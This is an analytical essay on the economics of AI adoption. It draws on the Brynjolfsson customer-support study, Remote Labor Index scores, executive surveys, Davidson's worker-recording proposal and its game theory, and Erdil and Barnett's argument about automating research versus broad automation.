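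### Learning from the best support agents

Customer support provides good evidence that AI can acquire skills workers have not put into words. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answer technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents work in the Philippines, and their customers are small American businesses. A typical chat lasts 40 minutes, and the agent spends most of it working out what is wrong. The best agents ask more questions before they suggest a solution. They also know how to calm an angry customer and explain a complicated feature simply, both of which are hard to write down in a manual.

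The supplier of the AI tool trained a version of GPT-3 on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by the best-performing agents. During a live chat, the tool suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

The company had a limited budget and only two people to train the agents, so it introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Members of the same team got it at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's performance after getting the tool with the change in other agents' performance over the same months. Agents with the tool solved about 0.3 more problems an hour, up from just under 2, a gain of 15 per cent. Managers had some say in who went first and might have favoured their best staff, so the researchers also estimated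 the gain using the date the tool first reached an agent's team, office or employer, and found a larger one.

With the tool, the less skilled and less experienced agents solved 30 per cent more problems an hour, and agents with two months' experience did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. This fits the idea that the tool passed on habits the best agents already had. Low-skilled agents also began to write more like high-skilled ones. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before it arrived, so they had evidently learned some of the skill.

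*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that AI shortened chats. Customers there gave higher ratings, whereas customer satisfaction at the American company hardly changed. The experiment also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

Support chats are unusually easy to learn from because the agents type everything and the company records how each chat ends. An office manager who settles a dispute in the corridor leaves no such record. Even in the support centre, managers shared some knowledge outside the chats. They met each agent once a week and might explain a new software bug or a change in tax law, which the AI could learn about only after agents had started using the information in chats. When the AI had too few past examples of a problem, it made no suggestion.

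Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the best agents followed the AI's advice more and more, although it made their work slightly worse. If these agents stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from. However, the tool used a 2020 model far weaker than those of 2026, so the study probably understates how much skill an AI can now extract from the same kind of record.

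### What AI can do and what firms do with it

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches each stage of AI's spread with a way to measure it. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, trials with professionals measure how useful a product is, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the final reorganisation. In 2026, benchmarks and surveys gave very different impressions.

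The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Earlier 2026 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on about 21 per cent.

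Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment over the past three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) puts the average gain in labour productivity at 0.29 per cent. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

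Timing explains part of the contrast. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, soon after the best agent had scored 2.5 per cent, so the survey can't show how firms responded to an agent that scores 41.3 per cent. Suppose a project takes a freelancer ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one, and the freelancer does the project if the AI fails. On these assumptions, trying the AI first saves time on average only if it succeeds more than one time in ten. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the average total rises to 10.75 hours, while at 41.3 per cent it falls to 6.9 hours.

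The executives' answers also fit how little their firms used AI. American employees reported using it for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI made them 15 per cent more productive during those hours, as it did the support agents, output over a 40-hour week would rise by about 0.7 per cent, which few executives would notice.

Freelance projects also leave out much of what makes office work hard for a newcomer. A client who hires a stranger has to explain the job in a written brief and supply the files, so somebody has already written down the knowledge the work requires. Employees often have to find out for themselves what the job is. An agent could therefore score 100 per cent on the index without knowing, for example, who at a firm has to approve a discount.

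Unreliable results are another reason for slow adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan points out that an agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, or might fail unpredictably at any of them. A firm can give the first kind of agent the tasks it always gets right, but has to check everything the second kind does. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

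He also argues that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would get 1.5 times as much done. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported would require AI to have sped up at least three quarters of their work. So either they overestimated the gain, as Anthropic suspects to some extent, or AI was already helping them with much more than code.

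Other figures show very fast adoption. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A year earlier, ChatGPT had just over 800 million, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual revenue rate of $100 billion by July 2026. Professional-level forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of that year.

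Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that user numbers mean much. In their guide to the normal-technology view, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT got its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on a given day. This objection applies less to revenue, since people who pay that much for a product presumably use it, but revenue doesn't show how widely the use is spread. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey published in August, found that 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI.

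Adoption therefore seems to be fast where the work is digital and the firm is large, and shallow elsewhere. The effects on jobs are similarly uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found little sign that AI was about to reduce total employment, but they did find that routine clerical jobs were declining while demand for skilled technical staff grew.

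### Recording a thousand people for four months

Davidson thinks that an intelligence explosion would change this quickly. In Forethought's essay on data, he assumes an AI that can learn a job from as little experience as a person needs. AI companies would still have to collect that experience. He suggests that, for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras. After four months, the AI would have 4,000 months of experience, or more than 300 years.

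The cost of recording would be manageable. Suppose a company recorded a million people across 1,000 kinds of job for four months, and paid each person an extra $1,000 a month. That would cost $4 billion, less than a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. A market for this kind of data already exists. Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with experts, reportedly had revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, though much of that would have gone on things other than expert work.

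Three hundred years is far more experience than any person needs to learn a job, but each recording would cover only four months. A recording of an accountant from May to August would miss the closing of the year's books, and a manager who hires someone in July won't know by August whether it was a good choice. Old emails and files could fill some of these gaps. Where they couldn't, the AI would have to wait for the outcome, as it would with a laboratory experiment.

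Recordings from a thousand firms would also teach the AI much more about what accountants have in common than about the habits of any one firm. Davidson accepts that knowledge specific to a single role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has it. A firm with five people in a role could provide only 20 months of experience in four months. That might be plenty for an AI that learns like a person, but almost useless to one that needs thousands of examples.

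### Why a firm might refuse

Davidson is more worried that firms would refuse to take part. A firm's private knowledge may keep it ahead of its competitors, and if it shares that knowledge with an AI company, those competitors may end up using the resulting AI. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. The laser physicists, who were in much the same position, answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing.

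One solution is for an AI company to pay a firm more than its secrets are worth to it. An AI trained on the knowledge of many firms could produce far more value than any of them could alone, so the AI company could offer more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in AI company shares. The firm might still refuse because its chief executive enjoys running it or overestimates what its data are worth.

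A firm may also gain by refusing to sell its knowledge when the others agree to sell theirs. Davidson imagines a sandwich industry in which Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their knowledge, the industry earns $9, or $3 each if they split it equally. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the firm that refused controls a scarce ingredient and takes $4 of the total. The two sellers share the remaining $1, less than the $2 they earned between them before. Each firm would rather be the only one to refuse and earn $4 than sell and earn $3, so the deal may never happen.

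An AI company could get round this by making an offer that takes effect only if all three firms accept. A firm that refused would then keep its original $1 instead of getting $4, so it would do better to accept $3. Such an offer would be hard to arrange in an industry with hundreds of firms, and competition authorities might object.

Davidson finds another kind of deal more convincing, in which the AI company trains a model on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it. The firm keeps its advantage, now stored in an AI instead of its staff. Learning would be slower because the AI couldn't combine the experience of several firms. This is close to the firm-by-firm learning that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but Davidson expects it to take much less time.

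Even then, managers might not trust the AI company to keep its promise, and employees who expect to lose their jobs might resist training their replacement by leaving out useful details. Davidson thinks that privacy law would be a smaller obstacle, since firms already store customer data with cloud providers, but that it could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries. He expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because once one firm has cut its costs with AI, its rivals will find it hard not to do the same.

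He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. He doesn't derive the figure from a model, and it wouldn't apply to courts or state schools, which don't lose customers to faster rivals.

The history of electricity suggests that Davidson's forecast of a year is too short, but the comparison is imperfect. An electric motor did the same job as the steam engine it replaced, at a similar cost, so factories had to reorganise before they gained much. An AI that could do an accountant's whole job for a tenth of her salary would save money on the first day, even if her firm didn't reorganise. Current agents can't do that, because someone has to check their work and handle the parts they can't do. So Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is more plausible if AI does only part of a job, while Davidson's is more plausible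 if it does all of it.

### Which jobs would AI take over first?

Davidson's timetable assumes that AI takes over AI research first and other work afterwards. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue instead that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers.

Erdil and Barnett begin with the economic value of research. From 1988 to 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Official estimates attribute 0.2 points of that to research by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public research, for a total of 0.4 points, or roughly 20 per cent of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more buildings and machines, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing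 knowledge. American firms also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. An AI company that wants revenue therefore has more to gain from ordinary work than from research.

Erdil and Barnett also think research jobs require more varied skills than people assume. Of the 14 tasks that an official American survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, such as writing papers and grant applications. It was enough for only one of the five most important tasks. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. They argue that by the time an AI can do all of that, it will also be able to do most routine jobs.

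The 20 per cent figure is a weak guide to how much research done by AI could add to growth. It describes a period when the number of researchers grew slowly, and AI might increase that number enormously. Some of the growth credited to machines also depended on research, because firms would have had less reason to keep buying machines if nobody had improved them. Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but deny that this would be its most valuable use.

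Critics reply that AI research is easier to automate than medical research because it needs no tissue samples, it is lightly regulated, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. AI researchers' high salaries also make it worth replacing them even with an AI that is expensive to run. Governments may care more about a lead in AI or weapons than about overall economic growth. None of these points depends on research having accounted for a large share of past growth.

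Events in 2026 fit the critics' view of AI research better. Erdil and Barnett had expected waves of disruptive automation across the economy before any dramatic acceleration in research. But at the start of the year, executives elsewhere reported almost no effect on jobs, and by the autumn, AI wrote most of the production code at Google, METR found that AI was probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, and mathematicians were crediting models with major proofs. Erdil and Barnett's argument fits the evidence better in biology, where people still do most of the laboratory work.

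AI companies may have adopted AI first partly because they build it and already own the records of their staff's work. An equally capable AI might take years longer to have the same effect in an insurance office. The early lead of AI research is therefore better evidence of where firms use AI first than of which jobs are hardest for AI.

AI has not completely taken over any research job either, and that is the stage Erdil and Barnett's prediction is about. At Google, people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes. If choosing research directions remains difficult for models, AI could still learn to do a typical office job from start to finish before it can run a research programme alone. But the forecasts suggest that research will be automated first. The AI Futures Project's contributors expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, whereas the executives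 surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by less than 1 per cent by around the end of 2028.
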